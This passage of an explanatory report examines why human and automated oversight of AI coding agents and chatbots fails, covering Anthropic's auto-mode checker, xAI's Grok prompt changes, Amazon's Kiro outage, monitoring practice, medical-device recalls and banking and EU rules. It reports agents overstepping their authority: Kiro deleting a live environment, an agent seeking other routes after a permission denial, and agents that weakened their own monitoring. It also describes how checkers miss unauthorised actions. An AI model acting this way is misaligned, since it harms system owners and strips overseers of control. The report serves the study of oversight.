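The testers had no stake in the code, since it wasn't theirs and nobody would have to repair it. They may also have reasoned, correctly, that a test environment held nothing worth protecting. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of those asked about permissions said they were more likely to approve a request in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the testers' approvals may therefore have been sensible, given where they were working.

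Research on rare targets suggests that giving reviewers a stake would help but would not fully solve the problem. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that more motivated people miss fewer rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards also helped, but that rarity had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted.

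On the other hand, two features of the study would tend to raise the testers' rate. They knew they were being assessed, which should have made them more careful than usual. Each also met a dangerous command within one session, while a real user may go weeks without one. The true rate for programmers working on their own projects could be well above 13.6% or somewhat below it, but it would have to be more than six times 13.6% to match the checker.

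Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and the article announced that auto mode, which uses the checker, would become the default. Auto mode lets the agent work longer without a person, and Anthropic says business teams that adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. On the other hand, the experiment reflects badly on manual approval, which had been Anthropic's own default. The independent survey and the file reports also support the finding that people stop reading, but there is much less independent support for the checker's 89%.

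Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence than its experiment. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using accounts that had agreed to share data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

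Users chose their own mode. Anthropic's guide recommends manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where an error is more likely to be serious. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would look more dangerous even if the reviewing were equally good.

The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions out of equal totals. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto-mode sessions would have contained serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning new users to one mode or the other and counting serious harm across all their sessions, flagged or not.

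### Do experienced users watch in a different way?

Anthropic's earlier study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), supports a more favourable view of the users. It found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

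Anthropic concluded that experienced users had changed their method of oversight rather than simply giving it up. Instead of approving each step, they let the agent work and stepped in when it went wrong. This is consistent with Salerno and colleagues' survey, in which about 69% of respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while they worked, and half set limits in advance. A programmer who watches the direction of the work may well notice a bad approach sooner than one who clicks "yes" to each command.

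The reasons for interrupting are less reassuring, because users mostly wanted better code. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or corrections, followed at 17% by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. Other users already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Some corrections may have prevented harm, but the study did not measure how many.

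Part of the increase would also occur even if users were no more watchful. Someone who approves each step can object by refusing a request, so they seldom need to interrupt. Once they stop reviewing each step, interrupting is the main way left to object. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start.

Interruption works best on mistakes that take a while. If the agent spends ten minutes rewriting the wrong part of a program, an attentive user has time to stop it and can restore the old version. But a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through its programming interface were irreversible, so watching and correcting is adequate for most of an agent's work. But because irreversible actions are rare, they are also the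 kind that people are worst at catching.

### Does an automated checker repair oversight?

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. By December it was the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in current versions of Claude Code. It addresses both ways the old control had weakened. The checker's reviews don't become less thorough after 50 requests, and auto mode sets aside users' broadest standing permissions, such as a rule allowing any Python program, so those commands come up for review again.

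If the experiment's rates held in real use, the gain would be large. Out of 1,053 dangerous commands, 910 got past the testers and 116 past the checker. Auto mode encourages people to give agents more work, so the number of dangerous commands may rise, but it would have to rise nearly eightfold before more got through than under manual review. The comparison of real sessions found a smaller difference, which a rise of about 2.6-fold would cancel.

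The checker did somewhat worse on real mistakes by agents. In March, Anthropic tried it on 52 cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee had authorised, and the checker missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged, so it left out any that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic called the 17% miss rate an improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed each action, which its later experiment found few people do.

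Oversight that once relied on users reading the prompts now relies on an automated checker, and most users have even less means of finding out whether the checker works. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review that covers five commercial agents, reports that the only alternative to constant prompts is often an AI reviewer over which users have little or no control. Claude Code lets users add rules for actions the checker must never allow, but the same company makes the agent and the checker, decides how to test them and chooses which results to publish.

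It is at least easier to test assumptions about a checker than assumptions about a person. A company can run the same 1,000 dangerous commands through the checker after every update and see whether it catches fewer. It can also have people examine a random sample of the actions the checker allowed, which would reveal faults that the test didn't cover. Whether this repairs oversight depends on the company continuing to do both after the first year of good results.

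Reviewing plans and finished work instead of single commands would also make better use of people's attention, but that attention is limited. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

People can also defer to an agent on larger decisions without noticing. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent to help with a statistical analysis. At each of four decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time, and only 15% mentioned the agent when they explained their choices. These choices weren't errors, since both options were reasonable, but a reviewer who follows an agent's randomly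 assigned preference that often may also approve a bad plan.

In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. By then, the user may not have read a prompt for hours, and the new requests come from a session in which the checker has repeatedly blocked actions. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model let routine actions through and referred all seven unwanted ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Some of those approvals were harmless, such as letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but 36% of participants let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

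Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. This relies on the same reading that failed in its experiment, but under better conditions, because a user who turns on manual mode for ten important commands has fewer prompts to read and more reason to expect trouble. An employer could check whether that is enough by occasionally inserting a harmless fake request into real work and counting how many people refuse it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests a similar remedy for visual searches, where people's tendency to miss rare targets has been hard to reduce.

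## Grok and Amazon, and who may change a live system

An organisation can also protect itself from inattentive reviewers by limiting how much any one person or program can change. Amazon and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, both had such rules, but at each company a change reached a live system without the usual review.

### How access grows

Under least privilege, the benefits office would not let the engineer who edits the assistant's instructions do anything else, such as suspend payments. The assistant could open only the file of the claimant it was answering.

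Two-person review means a colleague must approve a change before it goes live. If the rule exists only in a handbook, it depends on everyone following it, including in the middle of the night. Software that rejects any change without a second approval is harder to bypass.

A second reviewer adds less protection if they rely on the first. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the harmful changes they read. Two who work independently catch 84%. If the second trusts the first and reads only one in four of the changes the first approved, the two catch 66%.

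A change log records who made each change, who approved it and when. It doesn't prevent bad changes, but it helps staff find and reverse them. This matters because some faults are almost impossible to see in review. Roda's *When nobody checks the work* describes a worldwide Microsoft outage in November 2026, which the company said had nothing to do with AI. A later change had exposed a dormant fault from an earlier network upgrade. Someone who reviewed only the later change might have found nothing wrong with it.

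These controls tend to loosen in live use, often because of emergencies. If the payment system fails at night, the office will give an engineer full access to repair it. The next morning nobody has a pressing reason to take that access away, and the engineer may need it again. If 20 engineers each get one temporary permission every three months and the office forgets to withdraw 30% of them, after two years it will have 48 permissions that nobody intended to be permanent. Removing one can break something and bring an immediate complaint, while leaving it usually causes no trouble for years.

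Shared accounts cause a similar problem. A pilot team of six may share one login for convenience. When the project ends, a nightly report still runs under that login, so nobody dares to close the account. If someone later uses it to change a benefit rate, the log shows which account made the change but not which person.

AI agents often run with the access of whoever starts them. An engineer may have the right to delete a live database and never use it, but an agent working under the same login can do so. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, March 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to update a website. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were real and destroyed the live site along with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon, and wrote that he had removed safety checks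 by letting the agent both make and execute the changes.

An agent may also have access to the systems that supervise it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal monitoring during routine work, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on X, the social network that Musk also controls. In February 2025 users found a line in its system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and the company removed it.

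At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa even when they had asked about something else, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and admitted in a statement reprinted by VentureBeat that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes".

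xAI blamed an unauthorised change in both February and May, The Decoder (2025) noted. In February, one employee had been able to rewrite a live chatbot's instructions alone. Either xAI already had a review rule, which then failed twice in three months, or it introduced one afterwards that an employee could still get round by May. According to Neowin, xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they had bypassed the review. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the company needed to discipline an employee, fix its software or remove a whole team's access.

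They also could not tell how much the change had affected. Grok had questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust, and The Decoder reported that xAI had not clarified whether the May change was the cause. With the exact text of the change, a researcher could have asked Grok the same question many times, with and without that text, and compared the answers.

### Did xAI's new controls help in July?

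xAI promised in May to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It promised further checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and a team that would watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems its automated systems had missed.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later. It blamed an update to code that ran before the language model, and said the update had been active for 16 hours. The update had activated outdated instructions, including one to tell it like it is without fear of offending politically correct people and another to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The instruction about tone could lead Grok to answer extremist posts with extremist replies.

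Because xAI published Grok's prompts, outsiders could see that it had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and that it deleted this line on the day of the scandal. But they could object only after a change was live. xAI also said the harmful instructions came through a separate piece of code, so someone who read the published prompt would probably not have found them.

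The promised review would have helped prevent a repeat of the May incident if xAI's software enforced it. It would have been less useful in July, because xAI did not say that anyone had made the July update without permission. A second engineer could have approved that update without noticing its effect on replies to extremists. To catch the problem, xAI would have had to test the new version on a set of hostile posts before release. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its instruction to be brief, which went through the company's normal process and still made Claude Code worse.

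The monitoring team was the control best suited to the July incident because it did not depend on knowing the cause in advance. The incident lasted sixteen hours, which is a long time for a chatbot that posts in public, although part of that was overnight. xAI did not explain in its apology what the team had noticed or whether it had the power to switch Grok off. That power matters because a team that has to reach an executive at night before it can act will be slow, however closely it monitors the system.

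### Kiro and the deleted environment

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had played a part in an interruption two months earlier at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make some changes, that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

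Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and only in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon called it brief but did not say how long it lasted, and said that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

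The newspaper also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon assistant, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but in another reply said only that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both replies could be true if the failure was internal. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the two outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention.

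The two accounts of the December outage are compatible. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated the tools as an extension of the person using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the second approval that such changes normally require. Amazon emphasised the permissions of the engineer's role, while the newspaper's sources emphasised Kiro's choice to delete the environment and the lack of a second approver. The deletion depended on all three, so changing any one of them would probably have kept Cost Explorer running.

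Amazon went further and called it "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", since the same thing could happen with any tool or by hand. It could, but the tool affects how often it happens. Suppose an engineer with an overly broad role makes ten changes a week and wrongly deletes a live system once in 100,000 changes, or about once in 190 years. An agent with the same error rate that makes 200 changes a week would do it about once in ten years. If its error rate were ten times higher, it would do it about once a year. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if that is right, agents that make more changes will run into more of the excessive permissions that people have left in place.

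Four months after Amazon's denial, Eric Brandwine, one of its security executives, described agent behavior similar to what the Financial Times had reported. He said in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* that an agent asked to upgrade a database can keep trying to delete and recreate it, and that it looks for another route when told it lacks permission. This doesn't prove that Kiro behaved that way in December, but it does mean that removing one permission may not be enough if the engineer's login offers another way to the same result.

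Brandwine got better results by explaining to the agent why an action would harm a live system, but the agent can still misjudge or ignore an explanation. Amazon therefore also uses fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. These task-specific permissions come closest to least privilege, but software has to work out correctly what the task needs.

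### Who was the user in "user error"?

Calling the incident "user error" attributes it to the engineer who ran Kiro, but that engineer may not have set up the role. Somebody gave the role broader permissions than expected, and somebody should have noticed. Another person or team decided that an agent could use an engineer's full access and make changes without a second approval. Amazon has not said publicly who was responsible for any of these decisions.

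If the engineer had disobeyed instructions by turning off a safeguard, training might be enough to prevent a repeat. But if many engineers had the same role, another could repeat the accident even after perfect training. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, but neither side explained whether the engineer had approved the deletion or had switched the prompts off. Besides training staff, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, which suggests that it did not regard the problem as one person's mistake.

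By June 2026 Amazon had a clearer rule about responsibility. Brandwine said that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for any outage it causes, even if no person approved the specific step. Each agent has its own identity, so a log can record that an agent acted on Eric's behalf rather than that Eric acted. Investigators can then separate a person's actions from an agent's, which is impossible with shared logins. However, an engineer may be responsible for starting an agent without having had any say in what its role allowed. The engineer needs to know the limits of that role to make a sensible decision.

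### A bad week for Amazon's shop

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amazon's retail website then had four incidents of the highest severity in one week. On 2 March 2026, the site showed wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, summarising internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reported that this incident caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and that Amazon's assistant Q had contributed to it.

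On 5 March, an outage of about six hours stopped Amazon shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon attributed it at the time to "a software code deployment". According to internal documents, 6.3 million orders were lost, and staff had put a change into production without following the formal documentation and approval process.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail systems, put the outages on the agenda of a weekly operations meeting. An early version of the briefing for that meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" among the factors in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. It is unclear from the two versions alone whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed something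 embarrassing.

In a second public reply, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. As in December, Amazon blamed a person for the mistake and its own systems for letting it have a wider impact than it should have. The Financial Times corrected parts of its first report, which weakens the general claim that AI had caused the outages.

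According to the documents, Amazon lost 52 times as many orders in the 5 March outage as in the one on 2 March. None of these reports links the larger outage to an AI tool, so any evidence that week provides about AI-written code comes from the much smaller one. The change that led to the 5 March outage and the December deletion both went ahead without an approval that Amazon normally required. The stronger evidence therefore concerns changes that skipped review, whether a person or an AI tool wrote them.

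### What Amazon required afterwards

The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported, citing the Financial Times, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

The documents obtained by Business Insider describe a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure directly affects customers. Engineers on those systems had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal approval tool and use an automated system that applied Amazon's reliability rules. Treadwell called these "temporary safety practices" that would add "controlled friction". If the reset covered all changes to those systems, it did not single out engineers who used AI, and Amazon's denial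 could be accurate.

The broader rule also makes more sense. A rule limited to AI-assisted changes would not have covered the change that caused the 5 March outage if a person wrote it. It would also give engineers a reason not to disclose that they had used AI. But staff had skipped an approval process on 5 March, and they could skip a stricter one too unless the software blocked unapproved changes. The automated part of the reset may therefore have mattered more than the second reviewer.

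A second approval adds little if reviewers don't read the code. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether", though this is one person's opinion about a very large company. Reviewers who do read the code can still miss serious faults. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, described an AI-written change that looked valid and might have passed a quick review, but would have brought down his company's live database.

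### The price of a second signature

Neither company has published how much its new controls slowed it down. A rough estimate for Amazon has to use invented workloads. If each of the 335 systems had 20 changes a week and the extra review took half an hour per change, Amazon would need 3,350 more hours of reviewing a week, or about 84 people working full time. Over 90 days, that would be roughly 43,000 hours. If the reset prevented one outage like that of 5 March, this would amount to about 25 seconds of reviewing for each order saved.

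That leaves out the time engineers spend waiting, which may be a bigger burden than the reading. If approval takes two days, they have a reason to combine several small changes into one large one, which is harder to review and reverse. A delay can also leave a known fault or security hole unfixed for longer.

The work would fall largely on experienced staff. Nolan cites a 2025 survey by the software company Fastly in which nearly 30% of senior developers said that fixing AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. The cuts may not have removed many code reviewers, since many of the jobs cut in October were middle managers', but the company was asking for more checking while trying to run with fewer people.

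Checking each change should take much less time at xAI. A colleague can read a prompt in minutes, and testing it on a few hundred posts need not take long. Review is harder in an emergency, such as when a chatbot is praising Hitler and the second reviewer is unavailable. In that case, a company can let one person on duty restore the last approved version or switch the system off, while still requiring two people to approve anything new. If it instead gives that person full access to edit the prompt, it may forget to withdraw that access afterwards.

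### Did the remedies last?

There is little public evidence that they did. xAI did publish Grok's prompts, and outsiders used them in July, but the published prompts don't show whether a second person reviewed each change or whether anyone was monitoring the answers at night. The July failure came less than two months after the promises, but it had a different cause, so it does not show that xAI had dropped its review of prompt changes.

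The two-reviewer rule was part of Amazon's 90-day retail reset, so it would have expired around June 2026 unless the company renewed it. Treadwell promised "more durable solutions", meaning both fixed automatic rules and AI agents that check changes. Public reports do not show whether these solutions were ready when the 90 days ended, or whether the most severe incidents became rarer. Amazon could find out by counting how many changes to the 335 systems went live without two named reviewers before and after June, and comparing the outages that followed.

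The mandatory peer review at AWS had no announced end date. But in June, Brandwine argued that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions soon do it badly, and that Amazon should rely more on limits built into each agent's access. He was talking about approving an agent's steps, whereas peer review covers access to live systems, so AWS could sensibly keep peer review while dropping step-by-step approval. Access limits also avoid the problem of reviewer fatigue, but someone has to keep removing the permissions that agents no longer need.

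Amazon's priorities in the autumn were mixed. In November, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the company had revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use. That should reduce the pressure to produce AI-written code for its own sake. Bishop also reported that Velocity Labs, an AWS team, had turned an idea for an open-source AI model into a public release in less than a week. A team can work that fast and still have a second person read every change, particularly if the product is new and few customers depend on it, but the same pace would be much riskier on the checkout system.

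## How common lapses are, and what regulators require after launch

Amazon's outages and the other failures described so far became public because something had gone badly wrong. They show how oversight can fail, but we need evidence about ordinary practice to judge how often it does.

### What practitioners say gets in the way

In April and May 2025, the US standards agency NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI in live use. About 200 outside experts took part, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. Rao and colleagues sorted the participants' remarks, and passages from 87 papers, into six kinds of monitoring. For the benefits office, these would cover whether the assistant still answers correctly, whether its servers stay up, how well staff and claimants can work with it, whether anyone is attacking or misusing it, whether it obeys the law, and how it affects society.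 An office can keep the servers running well without knowing whether the assistant's answers are correct.

Participants named several barriers to monitoring. Competition rewards companies for moving fast, and one participant said customers had no incentive to pay extra for monitoring unless they already believed in it. Thorough monitoring is expensive, particularly if people have to review outputs or agents work on long tasks. The correct answers needed to check a model's output often arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive. When a system runs across many servers, its logs are scattered, so engineers struggle to reconstruct what happened.

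One participant was also unsure what an organisation should do after monitoring finds an anomaly. More money for monitoring would not solve that problem. The benefits office could score 500 answers a day, notice that refusals had doubled, and still do nothing because nobody had decided who is allowed to pause the assistant.

Monitoring can fail because employees put work questions to an AI service through personal accounts, which leaves nothing in the employer's logs. User feedback can also be biased. Study participants expected most people to ignore a pop-up survey and only the unhappy ones to answer it.

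Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how often monitoring fails. The participants had come to a workshop about monitoring, so they probably knew more about its difficulties than most managers do. The papers are not a fully independent check on their opinions, because the researchers added works that participants had recommended. The number of remarks on a subject also does not show how serious it is. Few people talked about compliance, which could mean that it causes little trouble or that few compliance officers attended.

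Technical research leaves a similar gap. Besides the shortage of realistic tests, Nirujan and colleagues found that existing tools could detect or document a problem but rarely connected the warning to a person who had to respond. Another team might have picked different studies, though. When the reviewers read 455 papers in full to decide which qualified, their agreement score was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements by discussion.

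### Why the available counts are hard to use

In the 2024 survey, more than half of American hospitals reported monitoring all or most of their predictive models. That comes closer to a count, but the survey covers one heavily regulated industry, so it provides little evidence about retailers or software companies.

A manager can say in good faith that the organisation monitors its AI because a screen shows that the servers are running. A survey could get more reliable answers by asking when somebody last scored a sample of the model's live output and what error rate they found, since those details are harder to give if nobody did the check.

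Figures from companies that sell advice or insurance need more caution. According to a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, quoted in American Banker, lawsuits over generative AI in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, or nearly elevenfold. But few people used such tools before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If use grew more than elevenfold, there were fewer lawsuits per user in 2025 than in 2021. Even if the figure is accurate, it may not show that the tools, or the checks on them, got worse.

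### How soon AI medical devices are recalled

Medical device recalls leave an official record, so researchers do not have to rely on managers' self-reports. In the United States, a recall can mean that the manufacturer corrects a device in use or takes it back. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices authorised by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%).

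Of those recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices that took the same approval route. Part of that difference may come from the age of the devices. A device cleared in early 2024 could not have had a third-year recall by the time the study ended, so a group with many new devices will always seem to have early recalls.

The researchers also calculated the share of devices that had not been recalled after a given time, using a method that allows for devices with a short history. The share was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five. Even with this correction, early recalls were more common. About 3.4% of devices had their first recall in the first year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

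Of the 182 recalls, 109 concerned diagnostic or measurement errors. Manufacturers had not resolved 108 by the end of the study, and 20 of those had been open for more than three years. Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test on patients or their data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Clinical testing might not have prevented the recalls, because companies that skip it may also be careless in other ways.

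Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found similar timing in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Half of those recalls came within 458 days of approval. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one.

Many of these recalls may have had nothing to do with AI, so the recall rate for AI devices doesn't measure how often the AI itself fails. In Ren and colleagues' data, 12% of products that combined software with hardware had a recall, compared with 2% of software-only products. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes about three-quarters of 113 recalls to software, but its examples include scans that the system lost or sent to several patients. Others include a weak battery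 and a faulty locking mechanism.

The studies also cannot show whether devices do worse in live use than in a pilot, because only devices on the market can be recalled. If a manufacturer finds a fault during a trial, it fixes the fault without a recall, so pilots would have a recall rate of zero even if they all went badly.

Early recalls are consistent with all three explanations for failures after launch: use on more patients may have exposed a rare fault, new hospitals may have differed from the test sites, or staff may have stopped checking. Early recalls could also mean that someone was monitoring the device and caught the problem quickly. If two manufacturers sell devices with the same fault, and one finds it after six months and issues a recall while the other never looks, only the first appears in the recall statistics.

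### What a fair comparison would need

To compare pilots with live use, researchers would have to follow the same systems through both and score them the same way. Hsu and Arnesen did part of this by comparing how six models behaved in safety tests and in production, but they studied the models' decisions, not whether people kept checking them.

A fuller study could recruit, say, 100 organisations before their pilots began. Independent reviewers would score a random sample of each system's output during the pilot, and again six, twelve and twenty-four months after launch, to see whether the failure rate had changed. The researchers would also record how many people used the system and insert known errors into the work to measure the share that staff caught.

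The study would not need many planted errors. If staff at one organisation caught 45 out of 50 during the pilot and 35 out of 50 a year later, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred comparisons. Organisations that know a researcher is testing them would probably check more carefully than usual, so the study would tend to understate any decline. It would also have to include systems that their owners had shut down, or the results would cover only systems still in use.

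### What American bank supervisors ask for

Banks had to think about models in live use long before chatbots. They use models to decide who gets a loan and how much money to hold against losses, and a model built in a boom can fail in a recession. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on these risks. Bankers know it as SR 11-7.

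The guidance asked banks for four things relevant to oversight after launch. A bank should keep an inventory of its models, so that none runs unnoticed. Each model should have an owner who is accountable for its use. People who did not build the model, and have no stake in its approval, should validate it. The bank should also monitor the model while it is in use, and review it at least once a year, to check whether it still works as products, customers and markets change.

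Validation included comparing a model's predictions with what later happened, as University of Michigan researchers did with the sepsis alarm. This comparison is easier for banks because borrowers eventually repay or default, but banks never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid.

On 17 April 2026 the supervisors replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps most of the principles but applies them more flexibly. It lets each bank decide how often to validate its models. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models may also find it relevant. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the Federal Reserve and the OCC set no size threshold in 2011.

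Under the new text, supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices. The old guidance was not law either, and the supervisors had adopted a similar general rule about guidance in 2021, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Even so, a bank's head of model validation now has a weaker argument when asking the board for a bigger budget.

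The revised guidance covers older kinds of machine learning but excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". So a bank has detailed advice for monitoring a model that predicts loan defaults, but not for monitoring a chatbot that explains loans to customers. The supervisors do expect banks to use their general risk management to decide what controls such tools need. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day as the guidance, announced a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, still described that request as planned.

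The exclusion is understandable, because a chatbot's output is harder to check than the number from a default model, which a bank can compare with an outcome. A chatbot writes a different answer each time, and there may be no single correct one. A detailed rule written in early 2026 might also have been out of date by the end of the year. But the older principles would apply well to chatbots. A bank can list the ones it uses, name an owner for each and have an independent team score a sample of conversations every month.

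Two parts of the revised guidance deal directly with the move from pilot to live use. A bank may decide that a model is too minor to need full validation, but it should still watch for conditions that would make the model important. A pilot with 300 customers would be minor, and somebody would have to notice when it reached 300,000. The guidance also describes "effective challenge", which is critical review by people with the expertise to find a fault, enough independence to report it, and enough standing to get the model changed. At Robodebt, Colleen Taylor had the expertise and independence but lacked the standing.

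### What examiners can tell the public

Examiners keep their findings on individual banks confidential, so outsiders cannot easily count how many banks neglect their models. Outsiders mostly learn of a failure after a large loss.

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades in credit derivatives. The bank's own investigation, published the following January, examined a new model that had made the traders' risk look smaller. Staff had to copy figures by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. JPMorgan had the kind of independent model review that SR 11-7 asked for, but the reviewers approved the model before anyone found that error. The investigation suggested that they may have hurried, and overlooked operational flaws, because the traders were pressing for approval.

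An auditor who only confirmed that a review had taken place would have missed the problem. Still, one large failure does not show that the guidance was useless, because nobody can count the losses it prevented.

Some banks also appear to have done more than they needed to. In 2025 the OCC told small community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate every model each year, presumably because some banks or examiners had read it that way. A small bank that revalidates a stable, minor model every year may have less time for one that has started to fail.

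### Four duties in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone further and made oversight after launch a legal requirement. The heaviest duties in its AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, and AI used for listed purposes, such as deciding who is entitled to public benefits or who is creditworthy. The Act calls the organisation that makes a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. In the benefits office example, the supplier would be the provider and the office the deployer.

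Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, reject or reverse its output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system in use and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A caseworker at the benefits office who noticed a run of wrong refusals would therefore need a way to reach someone who could switch the assistant off.

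Article 72 requires the provider to have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how the system performs throughout its life. The supplier could not rely on the pilot's results alone. Some of the data would have to come from deployers, so the quality of the supplier's monitoring would depend partly on how well the benefits office kept its records.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

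| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Starts for listed uses, such as benefits | Starts for AI in products, such as medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design for effective human oversight | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
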